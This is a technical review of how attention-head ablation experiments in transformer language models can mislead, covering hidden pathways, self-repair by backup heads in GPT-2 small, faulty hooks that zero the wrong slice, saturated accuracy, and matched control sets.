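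Researchers call the packing of several functions into fewer heads "attention head superposition", but they disagree about which of these models show it. Conerly and colleagues came to doubt that theirs did. A commenter on the OV-coherent model raised a similar objection, that Anthropic's task divides naturally into two heads and that the researchers had not at first recognised the algorithm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a clearer case, in which five attention functions share two heads, although this tended to happen only when each function's value and output matrices were mostly zeros. In either case, a head's output can depend on another head for its meaning, so the name matters little for removal tests.

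There is evidence of the same thing in language models. Chughtai and colleagues studied how Pythia-2.8b completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, including Italy and Rome. Others attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. Italy gets the highest score because both kinds of head raise it. Heads of the first kind raise the scores of related words even when those words don't fit the question. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Most of these mechanisms could not do the task alone. Chughtai and colleagues concluded this mainly by measuring what each head adds to the final scores, not by removing all the others.

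In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement attention layer, built from 100,000 simple features, to imitate layers of an 18-layer model. Each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. They call this a "moderate update" towards the view that functions are spread across heads. Induction heads may be an exception, since a single head mostly implements each one, according to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025).

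Coupling between heads can also affect how sharply they attend. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the heads in a model's second layer put only about 80% of their attention on the correct token, but concentrating one head's attention further, with the other heads active, often made the model worse. The sign of a head's contribution can also depend on the task. In a three-head model from *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), trained on two prediction tasks at once, one head contributes positively to one task and negatively to the other, and only the total over all three heads predicts well on both.

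### When later layers meet unfamiliar input

So far, everything after the heads has added, multiplied or rescaled, but feed-forward blocks also contain threshold units, which output zero until their input is large enough. We can add a later unit r = max(0, s − 3) to the invented model without normalisation, and have the model answer with the sign of s − 5r. In the intact model, s is always 2 or −2, so r is always zero and nothing in training would push the model to correct it. With h1 alone, s is 4 when the right answer is +1, so r is 1 and the total is 4 − 5 = −1, which gives the wrong answer. When the right answer is −1, s is 2 and r is zero, so the total is 2, which also gives the wrong answer. Head h1 therefore has a keep-one accuracy of 0%, although it carries half of the model's signal.

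Grant and colleagues call a unit like r a hidden pathway. They also measured how far experiments push activations away from the natural distribution. None of the experiments removes heads. All three modify or rebuild a vector in the residual stream:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes of input.
- A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, replaces the activation with its own imperfect copy.
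- Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which directions in the activation encode some variable and swaps that part between two inputs.

Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations by treating each set as a cloud of points and calculating the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural activations. All three methods produced distances above the baseline, although such interventions often change the model's answers as intended. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid, and their measurements do not establish whether the difference matters.

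Removing heads is sometimes harmless. For example, the invented model without h3 still gives the right answers if it has no threshold unit. Its sums of 2.5 and −0.5 never occur in the intact model, but only their signs affect the answers.

To illustrate the harmful kind, Grant and colleagues built a small network with three threshold units. It assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs from class B activate none. A researcher takes two inputs from class B and adds the difference between the class averages to each, hoping to turn them into class A. The network then assigns both to class A. For one input, the first unit becomes active, as it does for natural inputs from class A. For the other, only the third unit becomes active, which no natural input of either class activates. Someone who looked only at the network's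 answers would count both results as evidence about how it recognises class A.

A departure can also go undetected until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the same network with a context value v and a third class, C. The network classifies the altered input as A when v is below 0.75 and as C when v is above it, whereas natural inputs never become class C while v is below 1. An experiment that only tested values of v below 0.75 would miss this difference. Ruling out such dormant changes would require testing every possible context, which is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the activations moved.

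They also tried to reduce the problem with an extra term in the training objective for DAS. For each altered activation ĥ, they average natural activations that have the values the swap was supposed to produce, and call the result h_CL. The added penalty is

½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The penalty is low when ĥ is close to the natural average and points in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without making the swaps less successful.

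A modified version applies the penalty only to the directions that carry the variables. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial data with ten classes, where it lowered the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. With this version, 99.9% of swaps succeeded, compared with 99.7% with the usual objective. The directions it learned also worked better on classes left out of training. Across these runs, a larger distance in training was associated with worse results on the left-out classes and accounted for 73% of the variation in those results.

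The modified version has only worked in simple artificial settings, and its penalty reduces harmless departures as well as harmful ones. Smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out. The penalty also does not directly fix a keep-one test, because it works by adjusting the directions that DAS learns, and setting fifteen masks to zero involves no training.

### Telling harmful departures from harmless ones

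Grant and colleagues left open how to recognise a harmful departure. This is difficult because nobody knows, for a real model, which experiments gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used four language models, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B, and two tasks. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

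Each planted unit works like r in the invented model. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and stays at zero until the sum passes a threshold, which Liu and Chen set just above the highest sum on any of their test prompts. The planted units therefore change nothing in normal use. Liu and Chen then ran 1,405,500 interventions, mostly variants of activation patching, mean-difference patching and DAS. When an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted units and checked whether the answer flipped. If it did, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

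An altered activation's distance from the natural ones was a poor warning sign that a success came from the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each warning sign by ROC AUC, where 1 means that it ranks every wrong-mechanism success above every genuine one. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no higher than 0.62 on the other task. The scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes on the pronoun task were typically closer to the natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway allows a small, ordinary-looking change to alter the model's decision, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change.

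Their alternative looks at what happens later in the model. They record the range in which each later feed-forward neuron stays on natural prompts with the same answer. Then they repeat the intervention with every neuron held inside its range and see how much of the decision is lost. With m for the score difference between the two answers after the intervention, and m′ for the same difference with the neurons held in range, the result is

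max(0, sign(m) · (m − m′)) / typical natural size of m

A value of 0 means that the decision did not depend on unusual activity. For three of the four types of planted pathway, this test had an AUC between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These types are easy to detect because they push individual neurons outside their natural range, which is what the test detects.

The fourth type spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its usual range, so only the combination is abnormal. For this type, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refinement that first moves each layer's activity towards nearby natural examples raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but on the pronoun task it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. Liu and Chen regard this type as unsolved.

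They also found that DAS tends to find hidden pathways, because its training rewards any direction that produces the intended answer. On the pronoun task, when one of the easy types was present during training, between 81% and 100% of its successes came mostly from planted units. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. A high success rate for a trained intervention is therefore weak evidence about the model's own mechanism. A keep-one test involves no training, but choosing the best of many heads after seeing their scores could also favour hidden pathways, to a lesser degree.

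In the models without planted units, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen, where about 30% of successes on the verb task looked suspicious (49 of 154 in one setting) when Liu and Chen made DAS avoid the direction that normally carries the information. The low figure for standard interventions is reassuring only about the easy types, because on planted pathways the same criterion caught between 80% and 94% of wrong-mechanism successes of those types but no more than 2.6% of the fourth type.

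It would also be wrong to apply the 0.8% to head removal. Liu and Chen changed the residual stream at a single position, and in full activation patching the new vector came from the model's run on another prompt. A keep-one test deletes most of a layer's attention output at every position, and the resulting sum may be unlike anything the model produces naturally. Liu and Chen's test would need extending to check such an experiment, because it covers only feed-forward neurons at the last position. If removing heads makes a later head attend to different words, the test does not hold that head to its normal behaviour.

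## Experiments in which other heads respond to a removal

Every component after a removed head receives a residual stream without that head's vector, and may add something different to the stream as a result. The measured drop in performance therefore combines the loss of the head with the effects of these later changes. Researchers call it self-repair when the changes make up for part of the loss.

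Measuring self-repair requires the head's direct effect, here the amount its own vector adds to the right answer's score. If a head's direct effect is 0.6 and removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.4:

self-repair = direct effect lost − fall in the score

The result is negative if the removal also disrupts later components, so that the score falls by more than the head's direct effect.

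### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. The model scores the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

They traced this ability to 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last position in the text, where it changes the queries of three name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its score. Two negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its score.

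When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once by mean ablation, the margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, raised the score of "Mary" instead. Before the removal, only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers. Two had copied both names equally, and the other two had mainly copied "John".

The backups also reveal a weakness of tests that keep only a chosen set of heads. With the 26 heads kept and all others mean-ablated, the margin came within 0.46 of the full model's. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1. By this measure the smaller circuit is the better explanation, although it leaves out heads that matter once the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compares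 the margins. Even the 26 heads were incomplete by this test. A search for the heads whose removal made the two margins differ most found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

### From whole layers to single heads

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout. Dropout therefore cannot be the general explanation, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small. The experiments removed whole attention layers by resample ablation while the model completed factual statements. In the examples shown, a later attention layer's direct effect increased when an earlier one was removed.

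Late feed-forward blocks reacted too. They normally lowered the score of the model's leading answer, but lowered it less once an attention layer that supported that answer was removed. At middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score.

The second reaction is hardly a repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7, so the head's net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by 0.3. The formula counts 0.7 as self-repair, even though nothing has replaced the head.

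Earlier experiments had removed layers or used narrow tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens for each of seven models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. There was almost none on some tokens, while on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

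Part of the repair came from layer normalisation. Let S be the number by which the model divides the final stream before the removal, and S′ the number afterwards. Then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02 because the stream is slightly shorter. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rescaling offsets 0.19 of the loss without any other head or neuron changing what it does.

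Ablating one head in Pythia-160M reduced the norm of the residual stream in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation, measured on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Across models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, since they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

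Small groups of feed-forward neurons accounted for another part of the response to the removal. Many of them had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the removal. The neurons differed between prompts. For one head, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves "intentionally". They became more cautious after finding that the repair from normalisation is a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the residual stream. They suggest that many other cases of self-repair may also be uninteresting consequences of activations that never occur in normal use.

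### Looking for backups after the main heads are gone

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking for heads whose direct effect on the two names was large after the name movers were removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more general search that can be run without the right answer. The researcher supplies a set of main heads, and the method measures how much the effect of removing each remaining head grows once that set has been removed.

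Let z be the intact model's scores for all tokens, z_u the scores without head u, z_S the scores without the main set S, and z_Su the scores without either. The score for head u is

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_Su) − E(z − z_u)

The function E measures the size of a change v in the token scores:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ_i p_i · (v_i − v̄)²

p_i is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ discards changes that shift every score by the same amount, since these do not affect the output probabilities. A backup should have a high growth score because its removal matters little at first and more later. A head that matters equally in both situations scores zero.

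Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements on the intact model cannot find a perfectly dormant backup. In a simplified version of their example, q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, b is the backup's output and n is the output of an irrelevant head. Both b and n are normally 1, and the answer's score is

q + (1 − q) · b

With the main heads present, the score equals 1 whatever b and n are, so removing either the backup head or the irrelevant head, or slightly changing its output, has no effect. With the main heads removed, the score equals b, so removing the backup head lowers it from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant head still has no effect. A method that uses only each head's activation, the score's slope with respect to that activation, and the effect of removing that head alone must give the two heads the same rating.

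The proof does not cover every measurement on an intact model. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues could find the backups almost as well by checking which heads' outputs grew and shrank together with the name movers'. Measuring each head's attention to the indirect object worked even better, but this requires knowing what a name mover looks like.

### Three heads removed, then eleven

On the indirect-object task, Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and their own prompts. The intact model's margin was 2.57, and removing all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, to 2.29. The table compares the losses from removing heads separately and together.

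| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined. For random sets of the same size, the damage was roughly equal to that sum. Either group can largely make up for the loss of the other, but nothing fully makes up for the loss of both. Even so, about half of the margin remains.

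Gong and colleagues attribute the small initial loss to the backups, but their figures suggest that other heads also responded. Before the removal, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the margin, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Afterwards, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other 133 heads 0.39, increases of 1.11 and 1.17. The negative name movers probably account for some of the increase among the other heads, since one of them was repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct contribution rose most.

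Gong and colleagues tested how well the growth score separated the eight documented backups from the other heads. Its ROC-AUC was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard methods that use only the intact model. Measuring each head's effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting its original effect, gave 0.758, so the subtraction matters more than the removal alone. Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight heads with the highest growth scores were documented backups.

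Gong and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently damaging removal would make the same heads respond. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, overall change in the output and depth in the model. When they removed these sets instead, the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups' growth is specific to the loss of the name movers.

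The 0.941 is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing anything. It contained five heads that attended to the indirect object and copied names but contributed little to the intact model's answer. The growth score separated these five from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for the effect of removing each head alone. Three of the five were also on the original list.

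They then tested whether the reaction supports the answer. After removing the name movers, they froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth scores lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with large variation between runs. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method lowered it by 1.36, though none of them was a documented backup. This is further evidence that the reaction extends well beyond the backups.

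The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across twelve combinations of task, prompt form and removed heads, the growth score agreed with the repair measured by freezing in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads and ten others. Removing the ten with the highest growth scores always did more damage than removing random ones. Averaged over model families, it did 6.70 times as much damage, while removing heads chosen by a gradient method on the intact model did 6.86 times as much. This experiment measures damage, not whether a head acts as a backup, so it gives little reason to prefer the growth score outside GPT-2 small.

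### How the reactions distort the two tests

The name movers directly supply almost as much as the whole margin, yet the model loses only about a ninth of it without them. A leave-one-out test can therefore greatly understate what a head contributes while it is present, though it still correctly shows whether the model can do without the head. Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a fully repaired head is. Its direct contribution and the loss from removing it measure different things. They also point out that someone who only wants to know which heads belong in a circuit can tolerate some error, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest.

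The size of the error can depend on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, repeated the indirect-object experiment on six Pythia models, removing heads that copy the right name. They chose how many heads to remove from each model so that all six lost a similar direct contribution. They then repeated the removal with selected backups frozen, and again with the suppressing heads frozen as well. Suppressing heads lower the score of the name the model is about to give, much as the negative name movers do. The table shows three of the models.

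| Model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in margin | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, removing the heads slightly raises the margin, so a leave-out test would suggest that they do nothing useful. In the largest, removing them lowers the margin by about two thirds of their direct contribution. The main difference between the models is in how the other components respond, but someone comparing only the falls in margin might conclude that name-copying heads matter more in large models.

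Much of that difference comes from the suppressing heads. In the intact 410-million-parameter model they lower the margin by about 1.1, and they lower it less when the signal they suppress is weaker. In the 12-billion-parameter model they lower it by only 0.2, so weaker suppression can offset little of the loss. The losses from freezing show that the larger models still have protective backups. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, freezing both groups makes the margin fall by much more than the lost direct contribution, so the removal must also make some of the remaining components less helpful.

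A keep-one test changes all these relationships at once. Suppose a researcher keeps one of GPT-2 small's name movers and removes every other head. The backups can no longer make up for the missing name movers. The negative name movers no longer offset the kept head's output, which could make it look stronger than it is. But the S-inhibition heads, which supply the information that steers the name mover away from "John", are also missing. When Wang and colleagues blocked only this influence, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". A name mover kept alone might therefore copy both names and produce almost no margin, even though it can still copy as well as before.

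Removing all but one head from a single layer causes a different problem. Two of the name movers are in the tenth layer. The S-inhibition heads are in the eighth and ninth, so if the researcher keeps only one head in the tenth, that head still receives its normal input. The third name mover, the negative name movers and any backups in the last two layers can still react to what is missing. The model might then do well whichever head the researcher keeps, and the score would partly measure the later layers' reaction. This is another reason to compare the score with that of a run in which all of the layer's heads are removed.

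### Whether the reaction occurs in normal operation

Freezing shows that the backups' reaction matters after the name movers are removed, but it cannot show that the reaction plays any part in the intact model, where the name movers are never missing. The backups do contribute a little to the intact model's answer, but that doesn't show whether they normally contribute more when another head contributes too little.

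*The Hydra Effect* calls the behaviour surprising because components are never removed in normal use, so protecting against their removal looks like a waste of parameters. One conjecture in the paper is that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss. Rushing and Nanda consider another possibility, that several heads can do the same job and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Without that head there is no signal, so a later head does the job. This mechanism would divide work in the intact model and produce backups only as a by-product. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is the release of an opposing influence already present in the intact model.

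Evidence of a normal role has to come from runs without any removal. Researchers could look for ordinary prompts on which the name movers contribute little, and check whether the backups then contribute more. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream as models process normal text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, especially in the first two thirds of the model. Later components in those families therefore counteract earlier ones even when nothing is removed, and removing an earlier layer could reduce some of that counteraction. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers.

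## Faulty hooks, saturated accuracy and missing controls

Head-removal results can mislead even without unfamiliar activations or reactions from other heads. The code may remove something other than the intended head, the score may be unable to show the damage, or the researcher may have nothing to compare the damage with. In October 2026 Huang audited an existing ablation program and encountered all three problems while testing GPT-2 small on two short tasks. In the copying task, the model reads four common words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it must complete "Q: a+b=" with the right sum, for numbers up to 20.

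### Zeroing a slice after the output projection

A hook is a small function that a programmer attaches to a point in a network to read or change the numbers that pass through. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a result vector of 64 numbers, and the 12 results laid end to end make a vector of 768. The output projection turns this into another vector of 768 numbers, which the attention block returns. The program that Huang audited cut this second vector into 12 slices and zeroed a slice to remove the corresponding head, an easy mistake to make because the two vectors have the same length.

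After the projection, however, the slices no longer correspond to heads. Entry k of the block's output is

output_k = Σ_h (row k of W_O^h) · r_h

Zeroing 64 of these entries therefore removes a small part of each of the 12 heads' contributions and leaves the target head's contribution to the other 704 entries in place. A toy layer with two heads shows the error. Suppose the heads' results are r_1 = 3 and r_2 = 1, and the projection outputs (r_1 + r_2, r_1 − r_2).

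| Intended operation | Zeroing before the projection | Zeroing after the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Remove head 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Keep only head 1 | (3, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Remove both heads | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With the faulty hook, a keep-one test keeps a fragment of all the heads, mislabelled as one head. The last row can mislead anyone checking the code, because both hooks give the same result when every head is removed (apart from any constant that the projection adds). Huang instead checks the projection's input, confirming that the hook zeroes the requested head's slice and leaves every other number unchanged.

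Huang removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, once with each hook, and measured the damage to copying. The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

The mistake is easy to make independently. In *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, a question on the forum of the programming library PyTorch, the posted code zeroes a head-sized slice of the attention block's returned output, and the reply deals only with the order in which hooks run. The recipe in *The Hook System*, from the documentation of the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, zeroes the head earlier, while the heads' results are still separate. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes that this also zeroes whatever the head would have contributed after the projection. The masks of Michel and colleagues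 multiply each head's own term in the sum, so their method does not have the fault. But if a paper reports only that it "zeroed head h", readers cannot tell whether its method does.

Even with the right hook, researchers can choose how much removing a head affects later layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a method that runs the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second zeroes the head's result while forcing all heads to use the recorded patterns. Later heads then attend to the same words as before, and only the values they collect can change. Running a keep-one test with and without the recorded patterns would indicate how much of a lone head's failure comes from attention going to the wrong words.

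### Accuracy at its floor and near its ceiling

GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 arithmetic questions correctly, so no removal could lower its accuracy. On copying, it was right 99.5% of the time. Huang therefore also recorded the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer (its log-probability), measured in nats. The average was −7.44 nats for arithmetic, a probability of about 1 in 1,700, and −0.83 for copying, or about 44%. The model was thus only modestly confident on copying, despite its near-perfect accuracy. A removal that lowers the log-probability by 0.4 nats would reduce 44% to about 29%, and the right word could still be the model's first choice.

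Accuracy often falls to its floor in keep-one tests, as in the counting model of Zsámboki and colleagues, where it did not distinguish most of the lone heads. A continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer, can still rank such heads. If the right answer has a probability of 1 in 2,000 with one head kept and 1 in 200 with another, accuracy may be zero for both, but their log-probabilities differ by 2.3 nats.

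That ranking still describes a damaged model. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, removed groups of heads from small language models and measured the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct token. On a synthetic pattern-copying task, Pythia 1B had a loss of 9.92 when intact, 12.61 without a group of 25 heads, and 13.67 without any of the 56 heads in the same seven layers. Giving equal probability to every token in Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 would produce a loss of about 10.8. The damaged model did worse, which means it gave wrong tokens more probability than the correct one. Loss can measure this damage even when accuracy is too low to fall further, but it cannot distinguish the effect of losing the heads' contribution from that of a later layer responding badly to an unfamiliar summed input.

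Continuous measures can also disagree. When Xu removed nine heads from the same model on natural text, the right token's score fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign that later layers rebuilt much of the output. A duller explanation fits these two numbers equally well. A general fall of about 3 in every token's score, which would not affect the probabilities, would produce the same pattern. (Something real was lost, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%.)

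The margin avoids this problem, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends it over the alternatives when measures conflict. But the margin rises when the wrong answer loses support as well as when the right answer gains it. If a model with every head removed gives a wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one, any head that brings the two probabilities closer together will improve the margin, even if that head carries no information about the task. The separate log-probabilities of the two answers would reveal this.

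### Separate data and matched controls

Before measuring any head, Huang divided the 200 copying examples into two halves. Huang used the first half only to choose the five heads whose removal, one at a time, did the most damage, and the second half only to test them. On the second half, removing one of these heads did 0.412 nats of damage on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474), so their effect in the first half was not just luck. The order of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

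The five chosen heads might still have been no different from other heads. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. The layers had to be matched because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where removing a head can disturb everything that follows. The average damage was 0.029 nats per head for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets. None of the 2,000 sets came close to 0.412.

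The p-value, which says how often chance alone would do as well, is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of control sets and k is the number that do at least as much damage as the chosen heads. With B = 1,000 and k = 0, this gives 0.001.

Huang then tested whether the five heads matter for copying in particular. Subtracting the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying left 0.139 nats, so the same removals must have done about 0.27 nats of damage to arithmetic. Comparison with the random sets gave p = 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. Removing the five heads still damaged copying more than removing either kind of comparable control set, but there is no good evidence that the heads specialise in copying.

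The subtraction is also slightly biased against the hypothesis. When the right answer has probability p, a small drop in its margin (its score relative to the alternatives) lowers its log-probability by (1 − p) times as much. That factor is about 0.56 for copying and almost 1 for arithmetic, so the same disturbance lowers the log-probability nearly twice as much on arithmetic. Comparing margins would have removed this difference, though it might not have changed the conclusion.

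Huang repeated the original procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2.

| Measurement | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between faulty and correct hooks | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Heads shared by the two top-five lists | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on arithmetic | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Damage from the chosen heads (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
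| Damage from layer-matched heads (nats) | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying damage minus arithmetic damage (nats) | 0.139 | 0.492 |

The hook error and the advantage over controls both recur in the second model. Its copying heads also pass the specificity test (p = 0.001), so the failure in GPT-2 small does not generalize to all copying heads. The two models are too closely related to show how widely these results apply.

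### What the controls have to match

Huang's caveat about zero ablation applies to all of these measurements. Part of the 0.412 nats could come from the unfamiliar zeros, and Huang did not repeat the experiment with mean or resample ablation. The random controls offer some reassurance, because zeroing those heads did little harm. But zeroing a head that normally adds a large vector changes the residual stream more than zeroing one that adds a small vector, and matching the controls by layer does not correct for this.

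In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), removing one head from Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as removing control heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing controls with output matrices of similar size. Most of the head's apparent importance therefore depended on the choice of controls. The value that replaces the head's output can matter as much. In the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, zeroing a head cut an internal feature's activity by 57%, while mean ablation raised it by 7%. However, the printed code hooks the whole attention block's output, so it may not isolate the head.

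A handful of control sets is rarely enough. Xu used five per test, and by the formula above, five controls cannot give a p-value below 1/6. Xu instead divided the difference between the candidate heads and the controls by the controls' standard deviation. For one group of heads in the model OLMo 1B, the loss rose by 1.44, or 36 standard deviations. For another, it rose by 1.85, but this was only 1.8 standard deviations. The first score was so high because the five controls in that test happened to give almost identical results, and Xu warns against reading it as a sign of a stronger effect.

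*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) shows that results can vary widely from one random control set to another. In models that answer questions about images, Kadir and Sonntag forced sets of 100 heads to attend to the part of the image with the right answer, then to a wrong part, and measured the difference in the right answer's probability. Single random sets from the same layers as the supposedly visual heads scored from −0.34 to +0.84. None of the twelve sets of supposedly visual heads did significantly better than its random counterparts. Two earlier papers had each relied on one random set as a control.

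In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads' access to the image, and two sets of heads scored clearly higher than 250 random sets. To rule out general disruption as the cause, they also tried sets designed to be harmful, including whole layers and random groups of up to 400 heads. These scored no more than 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the better of the two visual sets. Gong and colleagues matched their control sets for damage for the same reason.

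### Controls for a keep-one test

A keep-one test needs a run with every head in the layer removed, which the original experiments lacked. *ShortGPT* (2024) reports that removing all attention from the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 7.60 to 7.65. Removing that layer's feed-forward block raised it to 12.35. A good keep-one score in this layer would therefore be little evidence that the remaining head matters.

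*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) includes such a run in a leave-out experiment on the 16 heads of a model's first layer.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the task | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| Four candidates | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four controls | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 3.963 |

The last row shows a floor of 12.9%, so removing the four candidates eliminates nearly all of what the layer's attention contributes to the task. Removing the four controls harms ordinary text almost as much as removing the candidates does, but doesn't harm the task. A sufficiency test would keep the four candidates, remove the other twelve heads, and measure where accuracy lands between 12.9% and 84.3%.

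A test that keeps four heads would also have to keep other sets of four for comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses this comparison in its sufficiency test, which checks whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than a chosen fraction of random circuits. Huang could assemble 1,000 controls by averaging single-head results, but each random set of heads needs its own run because the effect of keeping several heads together is not the sum of their separate effects.

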